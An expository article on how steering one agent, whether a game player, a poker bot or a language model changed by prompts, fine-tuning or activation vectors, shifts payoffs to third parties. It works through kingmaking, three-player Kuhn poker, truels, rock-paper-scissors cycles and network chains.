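# Third-party winners and losers when one agent in a population is steered

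## What it means to change one agent and count the effect on the rest

A third-party effect is a gain or loss to one agent because someone changed another. The agents can be players in a game, firms in a market, or AI systems that buy and bargain for people. The change can be as small as a new preference. These effects are easy to miss because the changed agent's own results may stay the same.

A puzzle illustrates this with three gladiators, whose strengths are 3, 4 and 5. On each turn, one gladiator must attack another. The weaker one dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the dead one had. The last one standing wins. If 5 moves first and attacks 3, it survives with strength 2 and loses to 4 in the next round. If it attacks 4 instead, it survives with strength 1 and loses to 3. Gladiator 5 loses either way, because the survivor of any first fight has a strength of at most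 2, while the gladiator who stayed out has at least 3.

A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. Switching gladiator 5's preference from attacking gladiator 3 to attacking gladiator 4 raises gladiator 3's score by 1, lowers gladiator 4's by 1, and leaves gladiator 5's at 0. Gladiator 5's own score therefore doesn't show that the change had any effect.

Game theorists call it kingmaking when a player who cannot win, or who gains nothing from the choice, decides which of the others wins. *Three-player impartial games* (Propp, 1998) gives a small example from Nim, where players take turns removing counters from a single heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three players and two heaps, one of one counter and one of two, the first player cannot win but can choose who does. If the first player clears either heap, the second player clears the other and wins. If the first player takes one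 counter from the larger heap, two single counters remain, the second player must take one of them, and the third player takes the last and wins.

A player at such a point has no self-interested reason to prefer one move over another. Edixhoven and Kosters (2018), in *Player preferences in N-player games*, tried to simplify three-player games while assuming as little as possible about the players. Their selfish player takes a certain win when there is one and otherwise prefers moves that keep a win possible. That rule still does not rank wins by players 2 and 3 from player 1's point of view. Propp describes two earlier theories that filled this gap by assumption. One has players follow a revenge rule when they cannot win. The other rewards players according to how recently they moved when the game ends, which in the Nim example would lead the first player to hand the game to the second. In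 both theories, who wins depends on the disposition the theorist assumes for the kingmaker.

### The third-party effect and its two parts

An agent's *disposition* is its lasting tendency to act in a certain way, such as to bargain hard or cooperate readily. *Steering* an agent means deliberately changing its disposition, and the steered agent is called the *changed agent*. A *third party* is any agent that nobody steered, or the person such an agent acts for. A third party is a *partner* if it deals directly with the changed agent and a *bystander* if it doesn't. If a developer makes a seller's agent bargain harder, the buyer it bargains with is a partner. Another seller is a bystander, and may lose too if that buyer later has less money to spend. An agent's *payoff* is what it gets out of the interaction, in money, points or chips.

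Write Uⱼ(d, s) for the average payoff of agent j when agent i has disposition d and the other agents follow strategies s, where a strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation that could come up. The average runs over whatever chance enters the game, such as the deal of the cards or the randomness in a language model's output. If somebody steers agent i from d to d′, and the others' strategies shift from s to s′ as a result, the third-party effect on j is

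Eⱼ = Uⱼ(d′, s′) − Uⱼ(d, s)

Adding and subtracting Uⱼ(d′, s) splits this into two parts:

Eⱼ = [Uⱼ(d′, s) − Uⱼ(d, s)] + [Uⱼ(d′, s′) − Uⱼ(d′, s)]

The left-hand bracket is the direct part, which is what j would gain or lose if everyone else kept their old strategies. The right-hand bracket is the response part, which is the effect on j of the others changing their strategies. Among the gladiators, the whole effect is direct because the two who remain after 5's attack have no choices left to make.

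The Ultimatum Game shows both the direct part and the response part. A proposer offers a share of $100 to a responder, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer used to offer $50 and, after steering, offers $20. A responder who accepts everything loses $30, which is the direct part. If the responder then learns of the proposer's new disposition and resolves to refuse anything under $30, it gets nothing. The response part is this further loss of $20, which brings the total to −$50. The order of the steps matters because the responder's resolve would have cost it nothing against the old proposer, whose $50 offer it would still have accepted. Measuring each change on its own would therefore give −$30 and $0, which do not add up to −$50.

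That responder hurt itself by not playing a *best response*, the action that gives an agent the highest payoff given what the others do. The best response to an offer of $20 is to take it. When there is only one third party and it switches to a best response, the response part cannot be negative for it. With several third parties, the response part can be negative for some of them, because one agent's best response can harm another. If they keep adjusting until no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone, they have reached an *equilibrium* (a Nash equilibrium). Theorists usually compute the full effect by comparing the equilibria before and after the change.

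*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction using causal models. A "post-policy" intervention happens after every agent has fixed its decision rule, so no agent can adapt. To compute its effect, one solves the original game and then alters the result. A "pre-policy" intervention happens early enough for the agents to adapt, so one alters the game first and then solves it. In the paper's running example, a worker decides whether to attend university and an automated system decides whom to hire. Suppose a lottery sends the worker to university. If the hiring system has no information about the lottery, it treats the degree as it did before. If it does have that information, it has reason to attribute the degree to luck. When a game has several equilibria, the pre-policy question has a set or range of answers instead of a single number.

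These two cases are extremes, in which either everyone sees the change or no one does. A partner will often notice harder bargaining at once, while a bystander may never hear of it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to such mixed cases by letting each agent choose its rule knowing about some changes but not others.

The result also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. A language model whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same has, in one sense, a fixed strategy, yet it will answer a rude offer differently from a polite one. Under the formula above, that reaction belongs to the direct part. An analyst who prefers to count it as a response can hold the others' actions fixed instead of their strategies. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*,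 using a simulation where a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis. In one run the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and chosen a different treatment. The researchers calculate that 45.6% of that effect came through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4% through the patient's condition. As in the Ultimatum Game, the effect through the agents alone and the effect through the environment alone do not always sum to the total, so the researchers measure the environment's part in reverse, starting from the altered scenario.

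### Why it takes three players

In a *constant-sum game* the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one agent's gain is a loss to others. With two players, the only third party is the other player, whose payoff changes by the same amount as the changed agent's, in the opposite direction. A developer who knows how much the changed agent gained or lost therefore also knows the effect on the other player.

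*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) recounts John von Neumann's proof that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. Steering one player therefore cannot push the other's average payoff below that value if the other uses this strategy.

With a third player, the three changes in payoff must still sum to zero, but the changed agent's payoff can stay the same while one opponent gains what the other loses, as with the gladiators. In three-player poker, too, a player can shift money from one opponent to the other without losing any. The equilibrium guarantee also fails, because gladiator 4 can do nothing to make 5 attack 3. Propp finds that in most positions of the three-player games he studies, no player can be sure of winning, because any two can gang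 up on the third.

A constant total payoff also doesn't limit how two of the three players can affect each other's payoffs. Any two-player game, including one where both players can gain at once, becomes a three-player constant-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. The two original players' options and payoffs don't change.

### How people steer language-model agents

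The easiest way to change an agent is to give it an instruction in its prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, play the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other receives whatever the first gives. With no persona in the prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average. A prompt that cast it as a generous decision-maker raised this only to 49.1%, while changing "generous" to "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The model's default was already close to an equal split, so the instruction had far more room to reduce giving than to increase it.

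The developer can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or with a new reward. The new disposition is then stored in the weights, so the prompt doesn't need to mention it. A third method leaves the prompt and weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used it on Qwen 2.5-7B, another small open model. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the answers. At each layer, they subtracted the average activity for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones. The difference is a vector that points from selfish to altruistic activity. During play, they multiplied this vector by a strength β and added it to the activity at layer 20 of the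 network's 28.

In the Dictator Game, the model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. The recipient makes no decisions, so this $40 increase is entirely a direct third-party effect. The model's stated reasons also changed, with the word "utility" appearing about 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and almost never at β = 3.

Steering away from altruism had less consistent effects. Down to β = −2 the model became slightly more selfish, but beyond that point its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model, in which case steering strongly against altruism would not produce selfishness. Strong steering may also have damaged the model, since at high strengths in either direction they saw answers whose reasoning did not match the final choice, and some that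 switched between English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, shifted behavior in both directions. They built their vector from the difference between generous and selfish play in the Dictator Game, then applied it in a Trust Game, where an investor decides how much to entrust to another player. Investment rose from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2% with the vector added and fell to 2.8% with it subtracted. The two teams used different models, vectors and scales of strength, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrast, but a developer cannot assume that reversing the direction of steering will produce the opposite behavior.

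A steering vector's name is a poor guide to who will benefit from it. The vector that made Llama give more also raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder in the Ultimatum Game, which can hurt proposers who make low offers. Sun and Zhang also built a forgiveness vector and tested it in a Trust Game where the other player had earlier kept everything. As they increased its strength, another language model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money. It talked about rebuilding confidence and proposed a cautious $30 or so. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) reports a related gap in negotiations between two agents. How often each agent thanked, apologised and made indirect requests changed with its own steering, but neither the agreement rate nor the price differed significantly. Measuring the effect on third parties therefore requires looking at payoffs.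 Sun and Zhang's games can supply these only in the simplest cases, because one model played them all against a partner who existed only in the prompt.

The bluntest way to steer an agent is to replace the model that runs it. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. They vote one another out until two remain, and the five losers then choose the winner. Across 999 games, when the finalists came from different companies, voters from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back that finalist than other voters were, even though the players had anonymous names. This preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to detect among Anthropic's.

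Swapping one voter's model could therefore change which of two unaltered finalists wins. The effect would be modest, because one vote out of five decides the result only when the other four split evenly. If each of those four votes is a coin toss, that happens three times in eight, so a lean of 8.3 percentage points in one vote changes a finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points. Murphy's ranking assigns each model a single skill level regardless of which models it plays with, and Murphy acknowledges that the voting pattern calls this into question.

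## Three-player poker: moving money between two opponents at no cost

Gladiator 5 could choose the winner because it had already lost, but a poker player can have the same power with money still at stake. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a small game in which one player can change how it bets so that one opponent loses more and the other wins more. The player's own average result stays the same, and neither opponent can gain by changing how it plays in response.

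Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and gets one card, and the remaining card stays face down. Player 1 may check, which means adding nothing, or bet one chip. After a check, the next player has the same choice. Once someone bets, each of the others must call by adding one chip or fold and give up the hand. Nobody can raise. The highest card among the players who haven't folded takes the pot. A bluff, which is a bet with a weak card, can win if everyone else folds.

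The game is small but has 48 situations in which a player may have to decide, according to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). Szafron and colleagues ran an equilibrium-seeking algorithm many times, looked for patterns in the strategies it produced, and proved that a family of such strategies are equilibria. They left open whether the game has other equilibria.

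Throughout the family, player 1 always checks on its first turn. The average payoffs per hand, in chips, are:

- player 1: −k(1/2 + b)
- player 2: −k/2
- player 3: k(1 + b)

Here k = 1/24 is the probability of each possible deal. Player 2 has one probability of betting with the 1 and another of betting with the 2, both weak cards, and b is the larger of the two probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1/4.

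Raising b from 0 to 1/4 lowers player 1's average result from −2/96 to −3/96 chips per hand and raises player 3's from 4/96 to 5/96. Player 2's stays at −2/96. Over 9,600 hands, player 1 would lose 300 chips on average instead of 200, and player 3 would win 500 instead of 400.

This third-party effect is entirely direct, since players 1 and 3 can keep their old strategies. Player 1 can't avoid the loss by adapting, because its old strategy is still a best response.

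### Why player 1 pays

In the simplest members of the family, player 2 never bets with the 1. At b = 0, player 2 never bets first. At b = 1/4, it bets with the 2 a quarter of the time and with the 4 half the time.

Player 3 calls such a bet only with the 4. If player 3 folds, player 1 always calls with the 4 and calls with the 3 half the time. If players 1 and 2 both check, player 3 always bets the 4 and bluffs with the 2 half the time.

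Player 2's bluffs help player 1. Player 2 holds the 2 in six of the 24 deals. If it bets in all six instead of checking, it breaks even overall, while player 1 gains one chip and player 3 loses one. Player 3 is worse off when it holds the 3 and player 1 holds the 1, because the bluff makes it fold a hand that would have won the pot after a check.

The harm comes from the bets player 2 must make with the 4 to support its bluffs with the 2. If player 2 bet only with the 2, player 1 would do best to call with the 3 every time. When player 1 holds the 3 and player 3 has folded, calling a bluff earns four chips more than folding, while calling when player 2 holds the 4 loses one chip more. Player 2 can be bluffing in only one deal, where player 3 holds the 1, but it can hold the 4 in two deals. Calling and folding are therefore equally good for player 1 when player 2 is twice as likely to bet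 with the 4 as with the 2.

Across the six deals in which player 2 holds the 4, betting instead of checking costs player 1 one chip in total. Player 1 holds the 3 in two of those deals, and half the time it calls and loses an extra chip. Player 3 saves one chip in total. It holds the 2 in two of the deals and would have bluffed half the time if player 2 had checked, but it folds to the bet. Player 2 wins one more chip from player 1 and one fewer from player 3, so it breaks even again.

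Over all 24 deals, player 1 gains b chips from the bluffs and loses 2b from the bets with the 4, for a net loss of b. Player 3 gains b. With b = 1/4, player 1 loses a quarter of a chip to player 3 per 24 hands, or 1/96 of a chip per hand.

When holding the 3, player 2 must also call player 3's bets three-quarters of the time instead of half. A player 2 who sometimes bets the 4 is less likely to hold it after checking, which would otherwise make player 3's bluffs more profitable. The extra calls don't change anyone's average payoff.

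### When player 3 comes from a different equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. This can fail with three players, and Szafron and colleagues give an example in which player 2 takes the loss instead.

Their player 2 expects a player 3 who bluffs with the 1 half the time and never with the 2. Player 2 bets the 1 a quarter of the time, the 4 half the time and the 2 never. It also calls with the 2 one time in eight when player 3 bets and player 1 folds, to catch bluffs with the 1. But the player 3 it faces bluffs only with the 2, so when player 2 holds that card, player 3 bets only with the 4 and every such call loses a chip. Player 2 holds the 2 against player 3's 4 in two of the 24 deals, and calling one time in eight costs it a quarter of a chip per 24 hands on average.

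Player 1 no longer pays, because against this player 3 a bluff with the 1 is worth twice as much to player 1 as a bluff with the 2. That is enough to cancel what player 1 loses to the bets with the 4.

| Average chips won per 96 hands | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 never bets first (b = 0) | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Player 2 bluffs (b = 1/4), and player 3 is the kind it expects | −3 | −2 | +5 |
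| Player 2 bluffs (b = 1/4), and player 3 bluffs with the other weak card | −2 | −3 | +5 |

A developer who steered player 2 toward this strategy would need to know which weak card player 3 bluffs with to predict who would lose money. Both kinds of player 3 use equilibrium strategies and earn the same amount, so the developer could not tell them apart by their skill or results. The developer would have to watch how player 3 plays, or test the changed agent against the agents it will meet.

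Player 2 can protect itself by betting the 1 and the 2 equally often. Szafron and colleagues show that this guarantees player 2 a result of −2/96 whichever of the family's strategies player 3 uses. It does not protect player 1, who still loses 3/96 if player 2 bets each of those cards a quarter of the time.

### A smaller game with the same freedom

*Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) simplifies the game further. Players 1 and 2 must check, so only player 3 can make the first bet. The cards are an ace, king, queen and jack, and the pot can start at any size. Billingham measures payoffs against what each player would get if everyone simply showed their cards.

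With a pot of five chips, player 3 can bluff with the jack at any rate from 1/3 to 2/5 and earn the same 1/12 of a chip per hand. At 1/3, players 1 and 2 each lose 1/24. At 2/5, player 1 loses 1/20 and player 2 loses 1/30.

Player 3 holds the jack in six possible deals. In the one where player 1 has the king and player 2 the queen, both fold to a bluff, and player 1 loses a pot of five chips that it would have won. In the other five, someone calls and player 3 loses a chip, to player 1 twice and to player 2 three times. An extra bluff in each of the six deals therefore costs player 1 three chips in total and earns player 2 three, while player 3 breaks even. Player 2 would do better to fold its king if player 3's bluffing rate were below 1/3, and player 1 would do better to call with its king if the rate were above 2/5.

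This freedom disappears when the pot is slightly larger or smaller than five chips. It returns at about 6.77 chips and above, where player 1 can move money from player 2 to player 3. Billingham cites numerical evidence that the three-chip pot in the original game is also a special case, and says it is unclear how much of Szafron and colleagues' solution holds at other pot sizes.

Billingham also found equilibria whose strategies don't combine into another equilibrium. A still more restricted version of the game has three equilibria when the pot is above seven chips. Player 1's safest strategy comes from the equilibrium in which player 1 never calls with the king and player 2 sometimes calls with the queen. Player 2's safest strategy comes from another, in which player 1 calls with the king and player 2 folds the queen. If both play safe, neither makes those calls, and player 3 can profit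 by bluffing more. When Billingham modeled players who keep adjusting their betting rates to earn more, the rates kept oscillating. For the version where any player can bet first, *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) also reports coexisting equilibria, with three in each of three ranges of pot size.

### Morton's theorem: when a mistake helps someone else

In these games, the player who moves the money loses none. In ordinary poker, a player's mistake can also move money between opponents. David Sklansky's Fundamental Theorem of Poker holds roughly that you gain when your opponents play wrongly and lose when they play correctly. In *Going Too Far & Implicit Collusion*, a post to an online poker group, Morton (1997) showed that this can fail with three players.

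The example comes from Texas hold'em, where players combine their private cards with shared ones. One shared card is still to come. The leader has a pair of kings. A second player, the drawer, needs a heart to complete a flush, and a third, the chaser, has a pair of nines and needs to improve it. Of the 42 unseen cards, 9 win for the drawer, 4 for the chaser and 29 for the leader. (Morton counted 46 unseen cards, and a reader, Erik Reuter, corrected the numbers.)

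Suppose the bet is $42 and the pot already holds $294. The leader bets and the drawer calls, which brings the pot to $378. If the chaser folds, its four winning cards become winning cards for the leader, who now wins with 33 of the 42. If it calls, the pot grows to $420, with these average effects:

- The chaser pays $42 for a 4-in-42 chance at $420, which is worth $40, so it loses $2.
- The leader's share of the pot falls from $297 to $290, a loss of $7.
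- The drawer's share rises from $81 to $90, a gain of $9.

Folding is the correct play for the chaser, and it helps the leader at the drawer's expense. If a developer trained the chaser to stop making such calls, the chaser would gain $2 a hand, the leader would gain $7 and the drawer would lose $9, even though nobody altered the leader or the drawer.

Whether the leader gains or loses from the chaser's mistaken call depends on the size of the pot. When the pot holds less than 5.25 bets before the leader acts, the leader gains from the mistake as well. Above 7.5 bets, calling is no longer a mistake. Morton's effect occurs between those sizes.

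Morton thought such situations came up "all the time", but Reuter doubted that they were common or costly enough to change how people should play. Neither had data from real games to settle the question. The example depends on all four of the chaser's cards going to the leader after a fold. If one of them went to the drawer instead, the leader would not gain from a correct fold at any pot size.

### The three-way duel

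A truel is a duel among three shooters, each with a fixed accuracy, or probability of hitting a target. A shooter who is hit drops out, and the last one left wins. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyse a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, each shooter does best to aim at the stronger of its two opponents, so the two weaker shooters both aim at the strongest. As a result, the strongest wins 29.0% of the time, the middle one 34.8% and the weakest 36.2%.

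Each shooter's chance of scoring the first hit is proportional to its accuracy, so the strongest hits first with probability 1/2.3, or 43%. That hit eliminates the middle shooter, and the strongest then beats the weakest two times in three, so its overall chance of winning is 29%.

Suppose someone steers the weakest shooter to aim at the middle one instead. The weakest shooter's chance of winning falls by only 1.1 percentage points, to 35.1%. The strongest shooter's chance rises by 14.5 points, and the middle shooter's falls by 13.4.

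Making a shooter more accurate can have a stranger effect. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives the winning chances for accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The same arithmetic shows what happens if a developer raises the weakest shooter's accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7:

| Chance of winning | Shooter at 0.8 | Shooter at 0.6 | Changed shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
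| After it, if nobody switches targets | 20.3% | 28.6% | 51.1% |
| After it, once the strongest aims at the changed shooter | 21.8% | 44.9% | 33.3% |

The shooter at 0.6 loses about 5 points from the direct part of the effect. It gains about 16 from the response part, because the strongest shooter now has a more dangerous rival to aim at. The developer has made its own agent better at shooting but less likely to win, and most of the benefit has gone to a shooter nobody altered.

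The weakest shooter is not always the most likely to survive, however. Suppose three shooters with accuracies of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 take turns in that order. Anyone may pass, and if all three pass in a row, the game ends with no winner. In one equilibrium the two strongest shoot at each other, and the weakest wins 81% of the time, the second strongest 17% and the strongest 2%.

In another equilibrium, the two strongest shooters both pass. The weakest must then shoot, or the game ends and no one gets anything. It aims at the middle shooter 82% of the time, because if it misses, the middle shooter may turn on the strongest. If the weakest hits, the strongest shoots it and wins. The strongest wins 75% of the time and the weakest 8%.

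The middle shooter wins about 16.5% of the time in both equilibria. It wins just as often if it shoots at the strongest on its first turn with any probability in between. Its choice can shift up to 73 percentage points of winning chance between the other two. Player 2 in Kuhn poker can likewise shift winnings between its opponents without changing its own, but the amount at stake is only 1/96 of a chip per hand.

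### Retaliation and payment

A player that gains nothing by favoring one opponent over the other has little reason to resist pressure, so a small penalty or payment from either could change its choice.

Billingham considers how an injured player can respond when the smaller poker game, with a five-chip pot, is played repeatedly. Suppose player 3 bluffs at a rate of 2/5, which favors player 2 over player 1. Player 1 can retaliate by calling with the king, which costs it nothing at that bluffing rate. If it always does so, player 3's profit falls from 1/12 to 1/15 of a chip per hand, and player 2 receives the difference. Player 3 gained nothing by favoring player 2, so this threat gives it a reason to stop. Players also change seats between hands, so the injured player is in player 3's position a third of the time and can then choose which opponent to favor.

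Retaliation fails if players 2 and 3 share their winnings. Player 1's calls with the king only move money from one ally to the other. Player 1 could also call with the queen, but it would still lose at least 1/20 of a chip per hand to the allies on average.

A payment can also make a losing move worthwhile. In the hold'em hand, Morton notes that the drawer and the chaser could meet in the parking lot and split their profits. The drawer gains $9 from a call that costs the chaser $2, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. The leader could make a counteroffer, but would pay at most $7 for a fold. The drawer's best offer of $9 is also worth $7 to the chaser after the $2 cost of calling. The best offers always tie in a three-player constant-sum game, because the kingmaker and its favorite together gain exactly what the other player loses. If both rivals can bid, money alone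 doesn't settle whom the kingmaker favors.

Both retaliation and payment require players to notice what is happening. As Billingham points out, they must estimate each other's betting rates from the cards and bets they see. If player 3 bluffs only with the jack, even an opponent who saw every card would need about 200 jacks, or 800 hands, before the gap between rates of 1/3 and 2/5 reached two standard errors. In practice it would take longer, because a successful bluff ends the hand without showing the card.

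In a truel, a player who shoots one opponent helps the other, who may then be a threat to the shooter. *Quantum two and three person duels* describes the case where none of the three shooters ever misses. Whoever shoots one opponent becomes the target of the other, who gets a free shot before the shooter can demand anything in return for the help. The first shooter therefore does better to hold its fire.

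## Chains and cycles of rivals: effects on agents two steps away

Any shooter in a truel can aim at any other. In many groups, though, each agent competes with only some of the others. A change to one agent then reaches the rest through the agents in between, so who gains depends on who competes with whom.

### A cycle of three types

Suppose a large population contains three types of agent, A, B and C. A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, as in rock-paper-scissors. When two agents meet and one displaces the other, the winner's type takes the loser's place. The types could be strains of bacteria, or trading strategies whose users switch to whichever strategy beat theirs.

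Write a, b and c for the three types' shares of the population, which add up to 1. Write pA for the rate at which A displaces B, pB for the rate at which B displaces C, and pC for the rate at which C displaces A. The shares grow or shrink at these rates:

- A: a(pA·b − pC·c)
- B: b(pB·c − pA·a)
- C: c(pC·a − pB·b)

A gains places from B and loses them to C, and the other two equations follow the same pattern. At the balance point no share changes, so every bracket equals zero:

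pA·b = pC·c, pB·c = pA·a, pC·a = pB·b

The shares that satisfy all three conditions are in the ratio a : b : c = pB : pC : pA. A's aggression therefore determines C's size relative to the others.

At equal rates, each type makes up a third of the population. Doubling pA changes the ratio of A to B to C to 1 : 1 : 2. A and B each fall to 1/4, and C, the type that displaces A, rises to 1/2.

The change helps A at first, because A takes places from B faster. But with fewer Bs, C loses fewer places and grows at A's expense. B can hold its share only if its gains from C make up for its losses to A. Since A now displaces B at twice the rate, that requires two Cs for every A.

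Making A weaker has the opposite effect. Halving pA instead raises A and B to 2/5 each and lowers C to 1/5. *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* (Frean and Abraham, 2001) found that the least competitive type is expected to have the largest population. The equations above don't guarantee this. With pA = 0.2, pB = 0.3 and pC = 0.5, A is the weakest type but has only 30% of the population, while B has half.

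Frean and Abraham also found that evolution within a type reduces that type's population. An A that is more aggressive than other As wins more places from B, but the resulting growth of C hurts all As. Aggressive As therefore spread while A's total population declines. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by each taking more of it, although here the effect helps all three types persist.

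### Which type survives

A population that starts away from the balance point never settles there. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008) show in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* that the quantity a^pB × b^pC × c^pA stays constant as the shares change. The population therefore follows a closed orbit, with each type becoming common and then rare in turn. Over a full orbit, each type's average share equals its share at the balance point.

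In a finite population, chance pushes the shares from one orbit to another until a type dies out. Each type wins when the type that attacks it dies out first. If C dies out first, for example, A displaces the remaining Bs and survives alone.

The smallest case has one agent of each type. If A displaces B, two As and a C remain, and C then displaces both As. C's chance of surviving is therefore proportional to pA. In this population, each type's chance of surviving equals its share at the balance point.

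In large populations, the rule is different: the weakest type is the most likely to survive. Suppose pA is 0.8 and the other two rates are 1, in a population of 10,000. On the orbit where C falls to a single agent at its rarest, A and B never fall below about five. C is therefore the most likely to die out, which leaves A, the weakest type, as the survivor. The gap widens as the population grows, and A's chance of surviving approaches 1. In Berr and colleagues' simulations, this rule mostly held above about 100 agents, and the small-population rule held below about 20. When two types tie for weakest, each can have an even chance of surviving.

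Starting from equal rates, a change to A has these effects:

| Change to A | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression doubled | Average share, or chance of surviving among three agents | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Aggression doubled | Chance of surviving in a very large population | near 0 | about 1/2 | about 1/2 |
| Aggression halved | Average share, or chance of surviving among three agents | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
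| Aggression halved | Chance of surviving in a very large population | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

The effect on B can be positive or negative depending on the measure. Doubling A's aggression lowers B's average share from 1/3 to 1/4, but in a large population it raises B's chance of being the last survivor from 1/3 to about 1/2. The average time to extinction grows in proportion to population size, so B may be worse off for a long time before it can benefit.

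Berr and colleagues apply their rule to an experiment with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a poison, another resists it, and the third is sensitive to it. The poisonous strain displaces the sensitive one quickly. The sensitive strain displaces the resistant one slowly, and the resistant strain displaces the poisonous one even more slowly. In well-mixed populations only the resistant strain survived, as the rule predicts.

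Later simulations show that the result depends on the cycle's length. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2020), in *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model*, put four types on a grid and weakened one of them. The weakened type's prey was then the most common type, provided the grid was large enough for all four to coexist.

Mansfield (2006), in *Stability and evolution in rock-paper-scissors ecologies*, found that three types on a grid coexist stably when they spread only to nearby places, but not when they spread over long distances. *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations of the rock-paper-scissors model* (2019) responds to a challenge from Menezes and colleagues, who had reported that other settings affect which type survives when killing and reproduction are separate steps. It found that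 the weakest type still generally has the advantage on large grids, although big swings early in a simulation can decide which type survives on small ones.

### A chain of three agents

In a chain, the effect of a change doesn't circle back through an attacker. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, like shops along a road, and each competes only with its neighbors. Each agent chooses how much to do of something, such as investing in its business. Its best action is its own incentive minus 0.4 times its neighbors' actions:

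- a₁ = b₁ − 0.4a₂
- a₂ = b₂ − 0.4(a₁ + a₃)
- a₃ = b₃ − 0.4a₂

Here a is an agent's action and b is its incentive, the action it would take if it had no neighbors. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes* because when one agent does more, its neighbors want to do less. Actions are *strategic complements* if the others want to do more when one agent does more, as often happens when rival sellers set prices.

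When all three incentives equal 1, agents 1 and 3 choose 0.882, and agent 2, which has two rivals, chooses 0.294. If agent 1's incentive rises by 0.1, agent 1 at first does 0.1 more, so agent 2 does 0.04 less. Agents 1 and 3 each respond by doing 0.016 more, and agent 2 cuts back by another 0.0128. These adjustments shrink each round and add up to +0.124 for agent 1, −0.059 for agent 2 and +0.024 for agent 3. Agent 3 does more because its rival, agent 2, does less, even though agent 3 doesn't interact directly with agent 1.

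Linear algebra gives the same answer in one step. Let G be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbors and a 0 elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The three equations become (I + 0.4G)a = b, so the equilibrium actions are a = (I + 0.4G)⁻¹b. The entries of the inverse are:

| Change in action per unit of added incentive | Incentive of agent 1 | Incentive of agent 2 | Incentive of agent 3 |
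|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.235 | −0.588 | 0.235 |
| Agent 2 | −0.588 | 1.471 | −0.588 |
| Agent 3 | 0.235 | −0.588 | 1.235 |

Multiplying the first column by 0.1 gives the three changes above.

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, read such an inverse as a sum over every path through the network, with longer paths counting for less. The one two-step path from agent 1 to agent 3 contributes 0.4², or 0.16. The two four-step paths, which double back, contribute 0.4⁴ each, or 0.051 together. Adding all the longer paths brings the total to 0.235.

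When actions are substitutes, the effect of steering one agent changes sign with each step along a path. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, describe how encouraging one agent discourages its neighbors and may encourage those neighbors' own neighbors. If the chain's actions were complements of the same strength, agent 2 would do 0.059 more instead of less. Agent 3 would still do 0.024 more, because the two reversals under substitutes cancel out.

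Calculating payoffs requires one more assumption, which comes from Galeotti and colleagues' investment game. An agent's payoff is its action times its marginal return (the incentive minus 0.4 times the neighbors' actions), minus a cost of half the action squared. In equilibrium the marginal return equals the action, so the payoff is half the action squared.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
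| Action before | 0.882 | 0.294 | 0.882 |
| Action after | 1.006 | 0.235 | 0.906 |
| Payoff before | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.389 |
| Payoff after | 0.506 | 0.028 | 0.410 |

Agent 3 gains 0.021, more than the 0.016 that agent 2 loses. The direct effect, with agents 2 and 3 keeping their old actions, is a loss of 0.012 for agent 2 and no change for agent 3. The agents' responses add 0.004 to agent 2's loss, because both its neighbors expand as it retreats, and account for all of agent 3's gain. A test that held everyone else's behavior fixed would therefore find no effect on agent 3.

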